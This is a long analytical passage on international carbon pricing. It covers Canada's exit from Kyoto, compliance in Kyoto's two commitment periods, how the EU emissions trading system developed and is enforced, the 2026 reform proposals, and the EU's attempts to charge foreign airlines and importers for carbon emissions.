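Canada ratified Kyoto in December 2002 under a Liberal government. The Conservatives took office in 2006 and said they would not implement it. But they lacked a majority in Parliament, which passed the Kyoto Protocol Implementation Act in 2007. This law required the government to publish a plan each year for meeting Canada's target, and the environment commissioner to audit progress.

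The commissioner's last audit, the Office of the Auditor General of Canada's *Kyoto Protocol Implementation Act* (2012), shows how little the law achieved. Canada's limit was an average of 558 million tonnes a year, but it emitted 732 million in 2008 (31 per cent over) and 690 million in 2009 (24 per cent over). In its 2007 plan, the government promised cuts of 282 million tonnes over the five years, but by 2011 it had lowered that figure to 27 million. Rules for industrial emissions, which were to provide more than 85 per cent of the cuts in the 2009 plan, never took effect. According to the audit, Canada was expected to exceed its limit by 805 million tonnes. Commissioner Scott Vaughan concluded that the government had not complied with the Act.

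Under the compliance rules, an excess of 805 million tonnes would have reduced Canada's next allocation by about 1,047 million tonnes, or nearly two years of emissions at the level of its first target.

On 12 December 2011, just after a UN climate conference in Durban, environment minister Peter Kent announced that Canada would leave the Kyoto Protocol. In his statement, printed by the magazine Maclean's in *Canada out of Kyoto*, he argued that the protocol could not work because it did not cover the United States and China. He said that to meet its target, Canada would have to either do something as drastic as taking every vehicle off its roads or send C$14 billion to other countries "with no impact on emissions or the environment". He also blamed the Liberals for signing a treaty they never meant to carry out.

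Kyoto had no fines, so the C$14 billion that some reports described as a penalty makes sense only as the cost of buying units. It works out at about C$17 for each of the 805 million missing tonnes. Carbon Market Watch (2013), a campaign group, put the unused units from the first period at more than 13 billion tonnes, including 5.8 billion held by Russia, 2.6 billion by Ukraine and 0.8 billion by Poland. Canada could have complied on paper by buying about 6 per cent of this surplus. Kent had a point, though, that much of the money would not have reduced emissions, because the sellers' emissions had fallen years earlier for other reasons.

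His complaint about the Liberals was also fair, but it does not explain why his own government's planned cuts shrank by 90 per cent in four years. *Hitting Bottom*, an opinion article in the Toronto Star (2011), called the withdrawal the lowest point in forty years of Canadian environmental diplomacy.

Canada gave formal notice on 15 December 2011, and its withdrawal took effect exactly a year later, 16 days before the first period ended (United Nations, 2011). The committee would not have judged Canada's emissions until 2015 or 2016, when Canada was no longer a party. Canada was the first country to renounce the treaty, according to Dawn's *Canada withdraws from Kyoto Protocol* (2011).

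Neither national law nor the treaty held Canada to its Kyoto target. Parliament had written the target into a statute, but the government missed the target, broke the statute and left the treaty without facing any penalty under Kyoto. Withdrawal was easier to defend at home because the United States, Canada's main trading partner, was not a party to the treaty.

### Full compliance and the post-Soviet surplus

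Every country that stayed in Kyoto met its target. Shishlov, Morel and Bellassen (2016), in *Compliance of the Parties to the Kyoto Protocol in the first commitment period*, compared each country's final emissions for 2008–2012 with its limit and its trade in units. Of the 36 countries that participated fully, 27 kept their own emissions within the limit. The other nine (Austria, Denmark, Iceland, Japan, Liechtenstein, Luxembourg, Norway, Spain and Switzerland) together exceeded their limits by about 1 per cent of the emissions that Kyoto capped in an average year, and covered the excess with units and credits.

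The 36 countries together emitted 2.4 billion tonnes a year less than Kyoto allowed. But Shishlov and colleagues attribute 2.2 billion tonnes of this to "hot air", the spare units of former communist countries whose emissions had fallen with their economies. Victor and colleagues (2001), who estimated the size of this surplus before the protocol took effect, noted that the name came from critics of the allocation to Russia and Ukraine.

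Shishlov and colleagues calculate that the group would still have met its combined target without the hot air. The group would also have met it if the United States and Canada had taken part, which would have reduced the margin by a net 1 billion tonnes a year. But they consider each change separately. If both had applied and their effects add up, the group would have missed its target by about 0.8 billion tonnes a year. Credits from the clean development mechanism, worth 0.3 billion tonnes a year, would not have closed the gap.

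Compliance is also weak evidence that Kyoto reduced emissions. To measure the treaty's effect, researchers would need to know what the same countries would have emitted without it. The largest falls, in Russia and Ukraine, began before governments negotiated the protocol, and the 2008 financial crisis reduced industrial output during the first commitment period. Comparing these countries with those that had no targets would not isolate the treaty's effect either, because governments that already wanted to cut emissions were probably more willing to accept a target. Carbon leakage, the shift of emissions to countries without targets, would also make national figures overstate the global reduction. Shishlov and colleagues did not quantify this leakage or the effect of domestic policies.

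McLean and Stone's projections give a rough idea of how much the treaty required. In their model, the US target was 1,271 million tonnes below the country's projected carbon dioxide emissions for 2010. The combined shortfall for all 35 countries in the sample, including the United States, was only about 800 million tonnes, an average of 23 million each. Without the United States, the remaining countries' combined target was therefore several hundred million tonnes above their projected emissions. They could have met it without any new climate policy, provided that countries with surplus allowances sold them to the others.

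Any effect on emissions is more likely to have come from countries that chose to cut at home rather than buy surplus allowances. The EU made some of these cuts through its emissions trading system, which capped companies' emissions inside Europe.

### The second period

At Doha in December 2012, governments agreed on a second period of targets, from 2013 to 2020. The EU and its member states took on a joint target, according to the text of the Doha Amendment published by the University of Oregon. Others that accepted targets included Norway, Switzerland and Australia. Japan, Russia and New Zealand remained parties to the protocol but took no new target. Canada had left, and the United States had never joined. Kent had put the share of global emissions covered by Kyoto at just under 30 per cent before the Durban conference and below 13 per cent after it.

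The amendment needed so many ratifications that it entered into force only on 31 December 2020, the last day of the period it covered. By then, the countries with targets had been following them voluntarily for eight years. All of them met their commitments, according to the UNFCCC's *Report of the Conference of the Parties* (2026). That record is less impressive because the governments most likely to miss a target had declined to take one.

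The parties are now closing the system down. The central log that recorded transfers of Kyoto units stopped operating on 31 March 2026. The clean development mechanism, which had registered 7,830 projects and issued more than 2.4 billion credits by November 2025, stopped accepting requests for new credits on 30 June 2026.

In September 2025 the Compliance Committee decided it did not need to schedule further meetings, according to the UNFCCC's *A pivotal year for the Kyoto Protocol and Paris Agreement compliance mechanisms*. Because there was no third commitment period, a country that had missed its second target would have had no future allocation to lose.

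## The EU emissions trading system: an enforceable cap that stayed European

The EU emissions trading system (EU ETS) has capped the carbon dioxide emissions of Europe's power stations and heavy industry since 2005. It was the first international carbon market, and it limits the emissions of companies rather than governments. It now covers about 40 per cent of the EU's emissions, according to Carbon Brief. The EU created the system largely to meet its Kyoto target, only a few years after opposing emissions trading in the Kyoto negotiations.

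### From a carbon tax to a carbon market

The European Commission, the EU's executive, first tried to price carbon by proposing an EU-wide tax on carbon and energy in 1992. EU tax laws need the agreement of every member state, and some governments would not share control over taxation even for the sake of the environment. UNICE, the main business federation, also lobbied steadily against the plan, and the Commission withdrew it in 1997. Convery (2009), in *Origins and Development of the EU ETS*, counts this as one of two failures that led to the trading system.

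The other failure came at Kyoto that December, where the EU wanted every industrialised country to cut emissions by 15 per cent. It distrusted trading because countries with "hot air", such as Russia, would profit without making any effort. The United States insisted on trading, and the EU gave way. Six months later the Commission suggested that the EU could have its own trading system by 2005.

Part of the reason was that most of the Commission's climate team moved on after Kyoto, and Jos Delbeke, an economist who had worked on the failed tax, took over and recruited other economists. The EU also had a target to meet and no obvious way of meeting it. Trading had a major legal advantage over a tax. Because it counted as environmental policy, ministers could adopt it by qualified majority, a weighted vote in which no country has a veto. In terms of Putnam's two-level game, the voting rule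 allowed a carbon price that the most reluctant government could otherwise have blocked.

According to Skjærseth and Wettestad's *The Origin, Evolution and Consequences of the EU Emissions Trading System* (2009), only five of the fifteen member states supported the idea at first: the UK, Denmark, the Netherlands, Sweden and Ireland. Denmark and the UK were already preparing national schemes, and the European Commission warned in its *Green Paper on greenhouse gas emissions trading within the European Union* (2000) that several small markets would cost more than a single large one. Modelling for the paper put the annual cost of meeting the Kyoto target at €9 billion if each country acted alone, and at €7.2 billion if energy suppliers could trade across borders.

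Germany was the main sceptic, and its industry had avoided an energy tax by promising voluntary cuts. President Bush's rejection of Kyoto in March 2001 helped change Germany's position. European governments wanted to show that the protocol could survive without the United States, and a carbon market was the most visible proof they could offer. One Brussels insider told Skjærseth and Wettestad that Bush's decision "united the EU in an extraordinary way".

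The Commission also made concessions. Member states would distribute the allowances themselves, and companies would get them free. Germany and the UK still wanted a voluntary trial, but lacked the votes to block a compulsory one. In July 2003 ministers adopted the system unanimously, and it began in January 2005 with about 11,500 plants in 25 countries.

### National allocation plans and the price collapse

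For the first period, from 2005 to 2007, each member state drew up a national allocation plan that set a total for its plants and a share for each one. The EU-wide cap was the sum of these national totals. The European Parliament had wanted a mandatory limit on each country's total, but the law only required each total to be "consistent with" a path towards the country's Kyoto target.

Every government had a reason to be generous. Suppose that ten countries take part, that each country's plants would emit 100 million tonnes without a cap, and that each government issues 90 million allowances (all figures invented):

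- The plants must cut 100 million tonnes between them, and the price settles at €20.
- If one government issues 100 million allowances instead, the necessary cut falls to 90 million tonnes and the price to about €18. Its companies gain 10 million allowances worth €180 million, while all ten countries share the damage from the extra emissions.
- If all ten governments do the same, there are enough allowances for every tonne. The price falls to zero, the extra allowances are worthless and nobody cuts anything.

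This is the free-riding problem of climate treaties, and it appeared inside a union that already had common laws and a common court. Skjærseth and Wettestad describe a "race to the bottom" in which governments hesitated to publish their plans before their rivals did. Poor data made the problem worse. The economists Ellerman and Joskow point out that governments lacked accurate figures for their plants' emissions. The Commission could reject a plan but had little to check the figures against. It cut about 290 million tonnes from the proposed totals, less than 4.5 per cent of the roughly 6.6 billion allowances issued for the three years.

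The first verified emissions figures came out in the spring of 2006. In 2005 the plants had emitted about 80 million tonnes less than their allowances permitted, a surplus of 4 per cent. The price of an allowance fell from around €30 in late April to €12 in early May, and to €0.50 a year later.

In *Over-allocation or abatement?*, Ellerman and Buchner (2008) calculated that the surplus of allowances for 2005 and 2006 together was only about 3 per cent. Even a small surplus could make the price collapse because companies could not keep these allowances for use after 2007. Once it was clear that some would be left over, nobody had a reason to pay for one. Some of the surplus probably came from real cuts in emissions, which companies made while the price was still high, so its size overstates how generous governments had been.

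### One cap for the whole Union

The plans for 2008–2012 were no better at first. In October 2006 the environment commissioner, Stavros Dimas, complained that the first 17 proposed a total about 15 per cent above actual emissions in 2005. But this time the Commission had verified data, and it cut every plan except those of Denmark, France, Slovenia and the UK, by an average of 10.5 per cent.

Some of the newer member states took much deeper cuts. Estonia received 47.8 per cent fewer allowances than it had asked for, according to the European Commission's *Emissions trading* (2007), and a later Commission release with the same title puts Bulgaria's cut at 37.4 per cent. The final cap was 2.08 billion allowances a year, about 6.5 per cent below 2005 emissions.

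In 2009 an EU court annulled the Commission's decisions on the Polish and Estonian plans, because the law left the choice of cap to the member states and the Commission had in effect made that choice for them. By then governments and the Parliament had agreed to abolish national plans. From 2013 there was a single EU cap, which EUbusiness reported as 1,926,876,368 allowances for the first year. It then fell each year by 1.74 per cent of the average annual total for 2008–2012. Because this base is fixed, the cap falls by the same number of tonnes every year and must eventually reach zero.

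The reform also generally required power companies to buy their allowances at auction. Industries that faced foreign competition still received free allowances, but under common EU benchmarks, which made it harder for governments to favour their own factories.

Governments had given up a good deal of control in less than a decade. Convery describes the change as gradual, with the Commission narrowing their freedom a little more in each round. Auction revenue also made the single cap easier to accept. According to the European Commission's *Questions and answers on the EU Emissions Trading System (EU ETS) review* (2026), auctions have raised more than €270 billion since 2013, and about three-quarters of this has gone to member states. The system redistributes 10 per cent of the auctioned allowances to poorer members. Negotiators in global climate talks have never had a comparable sum to share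 out.

Allowances stayed cheap even under a single cap, with the price below €10 from January 2012 to January 2018. The recession after 2008 had left companies with another large surplus of allowances. Most governments also let them cover part of their emissions, up to 20 per cent, with cheap credits from projects abroad under Kyoto. In 2019 the EU introduced the market stability reserve, which withholds allowances from auction when too many are in circulation and releases them when there are too few. The price rose tenfold between 2017 and 2021, to more than €80.

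### What makes the cap enforceable

Each year the operator of a plant must report its emissions, have an independent auditor verify the figures, and surrender one allowance for each tonne. The law set the fine for a shortfall at €100 a tonne from 2008, and an operator that pays it must still surrender the missing allowances the following year. Terra Daily's *Battle heats up over EU carbon market reform* put the price of an allowance at about €75 in June 2026. At that price, a company that was 10,000 allowances short would pay at least €1 million in fines on top of the €750,000 it would have spent to comply.

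A country could avoid Kyoto's penalty by withdrawing from the protocol, an option that a cement works in the ETS does not have. If a government fails to apply the rules to its own companies, the Commission can take that government to the EU's Court of Justice.

The Commission had wanted this difference from the start. In the UN talks after Kyoto, Japan opposed letting the UN take legal action against countries that missed their targets. According to Convery, this convinced the Commission that trading would have to begin inside the EU, where the Commission and the court could guarantee the system.

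The ETS could use common laws and a court that member states had already accepted, mainly for the benefits of a single market. A government that wanted to escape the cap altogether would have to give up those benefits too. The UK left the system when it left the EU and replaced it with a national scheme, although electricity generation in Northern Ireland is still part of the EU system.

### Emissions since 2005

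Between 2005 and 2024, emissions from the power stations and factories in the system fell by half, to about 1 billion tonnes a year, while emissions from the rest of the EU's economy fell by 17 per cent. The decline has since slowed. In 2025 emissions under the ETS fell by 1.3 per cent, and those from fossil-fuel power generation by 0.4 per cent, according to Commission data in Marine Link's *EU Emissions Trading System Sustains Downward Trend in Emissions* (2026). Emissions from German industrial plants in the system fell by 5.5 per cent that year, but the Umweltbundesamt, Germany's environment agency, attributes this largely to a weak economy.

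The fall since 2005 could also have other causes, such as recessions, competition from China or subsidies for wind and solar power. *The effect of the EU Emission Trading Scheme on emissions* (Bogachev and Venmans, 2026) is the most recent attempt to isolate the effect of the cap. The ETS covers plants above a certain size, for example those that burn fuel with a heat input of more than 20 megawatts. Bogachev and Venmans used this threshold to find comparable plants outside the system, matching each regulated plant with up to three unregulated ones that had similar emissions in the same country. They followed both groups to 2023. If a recession or a rise in gas prices affects both groups equally, any later difference between them should be due to the ETS.

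The study covers France, the Netherlands, Norway and the UK, because only these countries' registers include carbon dioxide from small plants. Compared with the unregulated plants, the ETS plants cut their emissions by an extra 12 per cent in 2008–2012, 18 per cent in 2013–2020 and 41 per cent in 2021–2023. The effect grew as the cap tightened. The average over the whole period was 22 per cent, or 14 per cent after allowing for shocks that hit some industries harder than others, such as a recession that hurts steel more than food processing.

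The 41 per cent figure is the least certain of these results, with a standard error that implies a range of roughly 21 to 57 per cent. The UK results were ambiguous, and the Norwegian sample was too small to show anything. Bogachev and Venmans nevertheless regard their estimates as a lower bound, mainly because governments began to regulate small plants more strictly after 2015, so the comparison measures only what the ETS achieved beyond those other policies. The estimates could instead be too high, since plants outside the ETS may have taken business from those inside it, but French data suggest that this effect was small.

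Bogachev and Venmans go beyond their evidence when they apply the 41 per cent to the entire system. They base their claim that the ETS is the world's most effective climate policy on the resulting saving of about 800 million tonnes a year. Their sample consists mostly of smaller plants in four countries, whereas electricity generation accounts for the largest share of the fall in emissions. They find bigger percentage cuts at the larger plants in the sample, which makes the extrapolation plausible but does not prove it. Carbon Cap Management, a firm that invests in carbon markets, funded the work.

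Other methods give broadly similar results. In the survey of earlier research by Bogachev and Venmans, two studies estimate what emissions would have been without the ETS from sectors or countries that it does not cover:

- Bayer and Aklin used sectors of the European economy outside the system. They found an average reduction of 10 per cent between 2005 and 2016, rising to between 20 and 25 per cent by the end.
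- Biancalani and colleagues used industry in seven countries outside Europe, and found a reduction of roughly 35 per cent by 2020.

Eslahi and colleagues studied power stations, where subsidies for renewable energy make the effect of the cap especially hard to isolate. They used electricity demand, weather, fuel prices and wind and solar output to predict emissions, and found that actual emissions in 2013–2020 were 19 per cent lower than predicted. Since their model includes wind and solar output, subsidies for renewables probably do not explain the gap.

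The evidence for the early years is mixed. Studies of the UK and Lithuania found no effect on emissions, while one of Germany found a reduction of 20 per cent. For France, Colmer and colleagues found that regulated manufacturers cut their emissions by 14 per cent in the first period and 16 per cent in the second, according to the investment firm Mirova, although Bogachev and Venmans give 8 to 12 per cent for the same study. Colmer and colleagues found no fall in output or jobs, which suggests companies did not cut emissions by moving production abroad. But the price was low for much of that time and most allowances were free, so the result is a weak guide to what companies will do at €75 a tonne.

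### Why the market did not grow beyond Europe

The Commission had global ambitions for the system. When Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein joined in 2007, it called their entry the first international agreement of its kind, according to BakeryAndSnacks' *EU cuts CO2 allocations by 10 per cent* (2007). In January 2009 it proposed linking the ETS with similar systems in other rich countries and creating a market across the OECD, a group of mostly wealthy economies, by 2015. The plan depended above all on a US trading system, which Congress never approved.

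Two carbon markets are linked when companies in each can use the other's allowances. The advantage is the same as for trade between two plants, but a link revives the problem of the national allocation plans. If one partner issues too many allowances, its companies can sell the surplus to companies in the other, and both markets lose their effect. Inside the EU, the Commission could cut a generous plan, and a single cap later replaced the plans. No authority can do either for two independent systems, so each government has to trust the other's future decisions.

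Australia showed how risky this is. In August 2012 the Commission and the Australian government agreed to link their systems in stages. Australian companies were to begin using EU allowances in July 2015, with trade in both directions by 2018. But Tony Abbott won the 2013 election on a promise to abolish the country's carbon price, and his government repealed it in July 2014, a year before the link was due to start.

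The EU has completed only one link with a separate national system, Switzerland's, in 2020. The UK's is likely to be next. The two sides have agreed in principle to reconnect their markets but were still negotiating in July 2026, and the Commission expected the UK to contribute financially to the EU system. Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein already apply most single-market law, and Switzerland and the UK depend heavily on trade with the EU. The market has therefore grown mainly among neighbours with other strong reasons to follow EU rules, much as Kyoto's ratifications clustered among EU members and applicants.

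Emissions trading has spread well beyond Europe. Winters (2026), in *The EU might weaken its landmark climate law*, credits the ETS with influencing schemes from California to South Korea. New Zealand and a group of north-eastern US states also have trading systems. Europe had borrowed the idea. The Commission's economists learned much of what they knew from a US programme that used permit trading to cut sulphur dioxide from power stations.

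China opened a national carbon market in 2021. It covered only power stations at first and later added steel, cement and aluminium. It began without a fixed cap on total emissions, and power stations received allowances in proportion to the electricity they generated, so emissions could still rise with demand. The government plans to introduce fixed caps later in the decade.

No treaty required any of these systems. A government that copies emissions trading can choose its own cap, give free allowances to whichever industries it likes, and change the rules after an election. These freedoms help explain why national carbon markets spread while the OECD-wide market did not. They also mean the schemes set no common limit on emissions. Carbon leakage therefore remains a worry, and the EU has tried to limit it by extending its carbon price to some foreign airlines, ships and importers.

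### The July 2026 reform proposal

The strongest pressure on the EU's cap now comes from inside the EU. Under current rules, the cap falls each year by 4.3 per cent of the base amount, rising to 4.4 per cent in 2028, and the EU would issue its last new allowances in 2039. Energy prices rose sharply after war with Iran broke out in 2026, and industry and several governments demanded relief. In March ten countries, including Italy, Hungary and Poland, called the system an "existential risk" to important industries. Italy had asked for it to be suspended. Spain, the Netherlands and five other countries urged the Commission to "resist gutting" the system.

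On 17 July 2026 the Commission proposed to loosen the system after 2030. The main changes, leaving aside those for aviation, are:

- The cap would fall by 3.7 per cent a year from 2031 to 2035 and by 1.7 per cent from 2036 to 2040, so new allowances would continue into the 2040s.
- Industries protected by the EU's carbon charge on imports would receive free allowances until 2038 instead of 2034, provided that they invest an equivalent amount in cutting emissions within the EU.
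- The market stability reserve would absorb surplus allowances at half the present rate.
- From 2036 the EU could buy credits for emission cuts abroad and issue additional allowances in return. It could also issue allowances against 250 million tonnes of carbon dioxide that companies remove from the air and store permanently.

The Commission argues that the present rate of reduction would bring the cap to zero around 2040, faster than EU law requires. The EU's legal target for that year is a 90 per cent cut from 1990 levels across the whole economy, and the Commission says its proposal is consistent with that target. The environmental group WWF estimates that the changes would allow an extra 2 billion tonnes of emissions, while Michael Bloss, a Green member of the European Parliament, puts the figure at 1.4 billion. The extra emissions could still be compatible with the 2040 target, because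 other sectors could in principle make up the difference, but those sectors have cut their emissions much more slowly than the ETS sectors.

Free allowances seem to weaken the incentive to cut emissions, although in theory they should not, because a company that emits less can sell the allowances it does not need. After the allowance price rose in 2017, companies with few free allowances cut their emissions by 7 per cent more than those with many, according to research cited by Bogachev and Venmans. The investment condition may offset some of this effect if the authorities can tell new investments from those that companies would have made anyway.

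The member states and the Parliament must still approve the Commission's plan, and they disagree about it. In November Euronews' *EU climate ambitions under threat as carbon market reform is softened* (2026) reported on a leaked compromise text that would shield industry from rising carbon costs. Environmental groups objected to the text's concessions on free allowances and foreign credits.

The Parliament's environment committee voted 54 to 31 on 7 December for stricter rules than the Commission's, according to The Brussels Times' *MEPs back stricter carbon trading rules, split with Commission's vision for 2030* (2026). The committee's annual reductions for 2031–2040 add up to about 30 per cent of the base amount, compared with 27 per cent in the Commission's version. It would also limit foreign credits to 140 million tonnes instead of 260 million.

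The dispute shows that although companies cannot escape the cap, the governments and the Parliament that set it can raise it by majority vote. A single government has much less power. Canada could abandon its Kyoto target with a year's notice, whereas Italy, one of the EU's largest economies, asked for the ETS to be suspended but is still bound by it. Even the ten countries that jointly criticised the system in March have had to seek changes through the EU's ordinary legislative process. The full Parliament was due to vote on its position later in December.

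## Airlines, imports and ships: attempts to extend carbon pricing beyond Europe

The Kyoto Protocol excluded international flights and shipping from countries' emissions targets. Industrialised countries were instead to limit these emissions through two UN agencies, the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) and the International Maritime Organization (IMO). A decade later, neither agency had agreed on a carbon price. The EU has since tried to charge foreign airlines, importers and shipping companies for carbon emissions under its own law, partly to protect European firms from competitors that pay no carbon price and partly to push other governments towards a common rule.

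### Foreign airlines and the law of 2008

In 2008 the EU extended its emissions trading system (ETS) to aviation. From January 2012 airlines of every nationality had to surrender allowances for each flight that took off from or landed at a European airport. The obligation covered the whole journey, so an American carrier flying from San Francisco to London had to count its emissions over Nevada and the Atlantic as well as over Britain. Airlines were to get about 85 per cent of the aviation allowances free, which kept the initial cost low, and the dispute was mostly about who had the right to charge for the emissions.

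Three US airlines and their trade association challenged the law in London, and the case went to the EU's Court of Justice. They argued that the EU was regulating foreign airspace, in breach of the Chicago Convention, ICAO's founding treaty. They also relied on an air services agreement between the EU and the United States that exempts fuel from taxes. The court rejected the challenge on 21 December 2011. It held that the Chicago Convention could not invalidate an EU law because the EU is not a party to it. It also reasoned that the scheme covered an aircraft only if it used a European airport, where the EU has full jurisdiction. The court held that the scheme was not a fuel tax, because an airline's cost depended on the market price of allowances and on how many it had received free.

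The ruling settled the matter in EU law but did not bind other governments. China forbade its airlines to take part without official permission, and Airbus complained that Beijing was holding up aircraft orders. India told its carriers not to hand over emissions data. In February 2012 more than twenty governments, including those of China, India, Russia and the United States, met in Moscow and signed a declaration listing possible countermeasures.

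The US Congress passed the European Union Emissions Trading Scheme Prohibition Act, with no dissenting votes in the Senate. The Act lets the transport secretary forbid American airlines from complying with the EU scheme if that is in the public interest. If the secretary had done so, an airline could have faced fines in Europe for failing to surrender allowances and penalties at home for surrendering them.

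The EU had already given way when President Obama signed the Act on 27 November 2012. Two weeks earlier, the Commission had announced that it would "stop the clock". The EU exempted flights to and from countries outside the European Economic Area (EEA), which consists of the EU, Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein. According to Beveridge & Diamond's *European Commission Proposes to Extend EU ETS to International Flights Beyond Europe* (2026), the EU described the exemption as a way to support ICAO's efforts to find a global solution. The exemption was meant to be temporary but has lasted ever since.

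The EU could legally enforce its rule by fining airlines that failed to surrender allowances and, as a last resort, banning them from European airports. But foreign governments could retaliate against European companies that had nothing to do with the dispute, such as Airbus, and the EU had no effective response.

### CORSIA: offsetting growth instead of capping emissions

In October 2013, less than a year after the EU's retreat, ICAO's member states agreed to design a global scheme. They approved it in 2016 as the Carbon Offsetting and Reduction Scheme for International Aviation (CORSIA).

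CORSIA lets airlines jointly emit any amount above a baseline, now 85 per cent of the industry's 2019 emissions, as long as they buy credits for the excess. Each credit represents a tonne of emissions that a project elsewhere has avoided or absorbed, for example by protecting a forest. The number of credits an airline must buy is its own emissions in tonnes multiplied by a "growth factor", the fraction of the industry's emissions that lies above the baseline.

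Suppose that airlines emitted 100 million tonnes on the covered routes in 2019 and now emit 120 million, and that a credit costs €15 (all figures invented):

- The baseline is 85 million tonnes, so airlines must offset 35 million. The growth factor is 35 divided by 120, or about 29 per cent.
- An airline that emits 12 million tonnes buys 3.5 million credits and pays nothing for its other 8.5 million tonnes.
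- If that airline cuts its emissions by one tonne, it saves about 0.29 of a credit, worth a little over €4. In the ETS it would save a whole allowance, worth about €75 in June 2026.

CORSIA's effect on the climate is also less certain than that of a cap, which fixes total emissions. The airlines in the example still emit 120 million tonnes, and net emissions depend on the quality of the credits they buy. If half of the credits come from projects that would have gone ahead anyway, net emissions are 102.5 million tonnes instead of 85 million. Kyoto's credits from developing countries had the same weakness.

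Governments have also adjusted the baseline in the airlines' favour. They originally chose average emissions for 2019 and 2020. When the pandemic grounded most flights in 2020, ICAO's council dropped that year, because including it would have lowered the baseline and raised the airlines' costs. Emissions stayed below the 2019 level, so airlines owed no credits for 2021 to 2023. They have until January 2028 to hand in their first credits, which cover 2024 to 2026.

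CORSIA applies only to routes between two participating countries, and China, India and Brazil have not joined, according to GreenAir News. Euronews (2026) cites an estimate by Aviation Benefits Beyond Borders, an industry campaign, that the scheme covers about 60 per cent of carbon dioxide from international aviation. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) notes that ICAO expects emissions to keep growing above the baseline because of this partial participation. ICAO cannot fine airlines and leaves enforcement to each country.

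The EU's law probably hastened CORSIA. ICAO had been responsible for emissions from international aviation since 1997, but it began to design a scheme only after the EU showed it was willing to act alone. ICAO (2026) acknowledges that the EU and its member states played an "instrumental role" in building the consensus. But governments that mainly wanted to keep the EU from applying its law to long-haul flights again had little reason to agree on anything strict. Once CORSIA existed, airlines and foreign governments could also cite it as a reason for the EU not to apply its own, much higher carbon price to those flights.

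### The 5,000-kilometre proposal

EU law required the Commission to assess CORSIA by July 2026. The criteria included whether the scheme was in line with the Paris Agreement and whether participating countries accounted for more than 70 per cent of international aviation emissions. The Commission concluded that CORSIA had not met the criteria, so it had to propose extending the ETS "as appropriate" to flights leaving the EEA.

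On 17 July the European Commission proposed requiring allowances, from 2029, for flights that leave the EEA and land within 5,000 kilometres of Frankfurt airport. The 2008 law covered flights in both directions, but the proposal would cover only departures. A flight from Paris to Dubai would need allowances, but the return flight would not. Turkey, Saudi Arabia and North Africa are within the distance limit, while the United States, China, India, Brazil and Japan are beyond it. Airlines could deduct what they had already paid under CORSIA. Private jets would lose most of their current exemptions, even on longer routes.

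The campaign group T&E calculates that the plan would extend the ETS to cover about 21 million more tonnes of carbon dioxide and leave 47 per cent of European aviation emissions without a carbon price. The group estimates in *EU takes half-hearted step towards taxing international flights* that the EU will forgo about €4.2 billion in revenue by leaving out the longer flights.

The 5,000-kilometre limit makes little sense as climate policy. In its explanatory text, the Commission attributes the growth in aviation emissions to long-haul flights and argues that they "should be covered by a meaningful carbon price", yet its proposal exempts the longest of them. *EU expands aviation carbon market as doubts grow over global emissions rules* (De Briant, 2026) attributes the limit to fear of a backlash from the United States and China like that of 2012. Aoife O'Leary of the environmental group Opportunity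 Green accused the Commission of giving in "to bullies". She pointed out that North Africa is included even though it has relatively little air traffic with Europe.

Although the proposal left out American routes, the US Department of Transportation said it was "deeply concerned" and would take "appropriate steps as needed" to protect American businesses. ICAO objected on the day of the proposal that the extension would undermine the only global measure for aviation emissions and could charge airlines twice for the same emissions. The second objection is weak, given the planned deduction. *UN rejects EU carbon pricing for flights to Middle East* (Lecca, 2026) reports that the Commission had already met opposition to its earlier option of covering all departing flights. Saudi Arabia and Qatar, whose routes to Europe would be affected, have since opposed the plan at ICAO, according to *Ausweitung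 des EU-Emissionshandels stößt bei ICAO-Versammlung auf Widerstand* (airliners.de, 2026).

The charge would run for four years and depend on another review of CORSIA, due by 2032, according to Clifford Chance's *EU ETS Phase V* (2026). If CORSIA is working by then, the Commission would limit the ETS to flights within Europe and to a few partners such as the UK. Otherwise, it may extend the charge to all departing flights, including those to the United States. The American Action Forum's *U.S.-EU Aviation Carbon-price Battle Ahead* (2026) warns that a full extension would probably cost US airlines at least €9 billion a year. That looks high next to T&E's figure of €4.2 billion, which covers airlines of every nationality.

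The Commission is in effect repeating its 2012 tactic on a smaller scale, threatening to extend its own rule unless governments improve the global one. Peter Liese, who is steering the plan through the European Parliament, has previously opposed charging for all departing flights. If other governments expect the EU to back down again, the threat will give them little reason to strengthen CORSIA.

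### The carbon charge on imports

The EU's carbon border adjustment mechanism (CBAM) charges importers for the emissions from producing iron and steel, aluminium, cement, fertilisers, hydrogen and electricity abroad. For the first two years, importers only had to report these emissions. The charge applies to goods imported from January 2026, and importers will start buying certificates for them in 2027. CBAM is meant to replace free allowances as the EU's main protection against carbon leakage.

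Suppose that a company imports 1,000 tonnes of steel, and that making each tonne emitted 2 tonnes of carbon dioxide. The figures are invented, except for the allowance price of €75:

1. The importer declares 2,000 tonnes of emissions.
2. It subtracts the free allowances that a European producer would receive for the same amount of steel. If these cover 1,200 tonnes, 800 remain.
3. It pays the ETS price for each remaining tonne, which comes to €60,000.
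4. It deducts any carbon price that the producer has already paid at home. If that was €20,000, the importer owes €40,000.

The charge will rise as the EU withdraws free allowances from its own industry. Once none are left, the charge on the same shipment would be €130,000 after the deduction. The Commission's July 2026 proposal to withdraw free allowances more slowly would therefore slow the increase for importers.

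Foreign governments have found CBAM harder to resist than the airline rule. China could order its airlines not to surrender allowances, but it cannot order European steel importers not to pay a European authority. Foreign governments can still retaliate or complain, and Russia began a dispute at the World Trade Organization in 2025.

The deduction in the fourth step also gives other governments a reason to introduce their own carbon prices. Exporters to Europe will pay for their emissions anyway, so a government that charges them first keeps revenue that would otherwise go to the EU.

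The clearest response to CBAM came from Turkey, which sells large amounts of steel and cement to the EU and passed a climate law in July 2025 that provides for an emissions trading system. India attacks CBAM as unfair but has set up a trading scheme that limits emissions per tonne of product in industries such as aluminium and cement. Since 2021, China has expanded its carbon market to industries that CBAM also covers, but it had planned to include heavy industry long before then.

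The Commission believes that CBAM and the ETS have helped persuade "many other countries" to price carbon. It cites a World Bank estimate that carbon prices now apply to about 30 per cent of global emissions. The figure is weak evidence for CBAM's influence, since it includes the ETS itself and many schemes older than the border charge. The Commission also wants to offer other governments "ETS as a service", meaning help with pricing emissions that the ETS does not cover.

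CBAM can spread carbon prices without spreading a limit on emissions. A government can satisfy the EU by pricing carbon only in exporting industries, without capping emissions. Companies can also send their cleanest steel to Europe and sell the rest elsewhere, which reduces their CBAM bill without changing total emissions.

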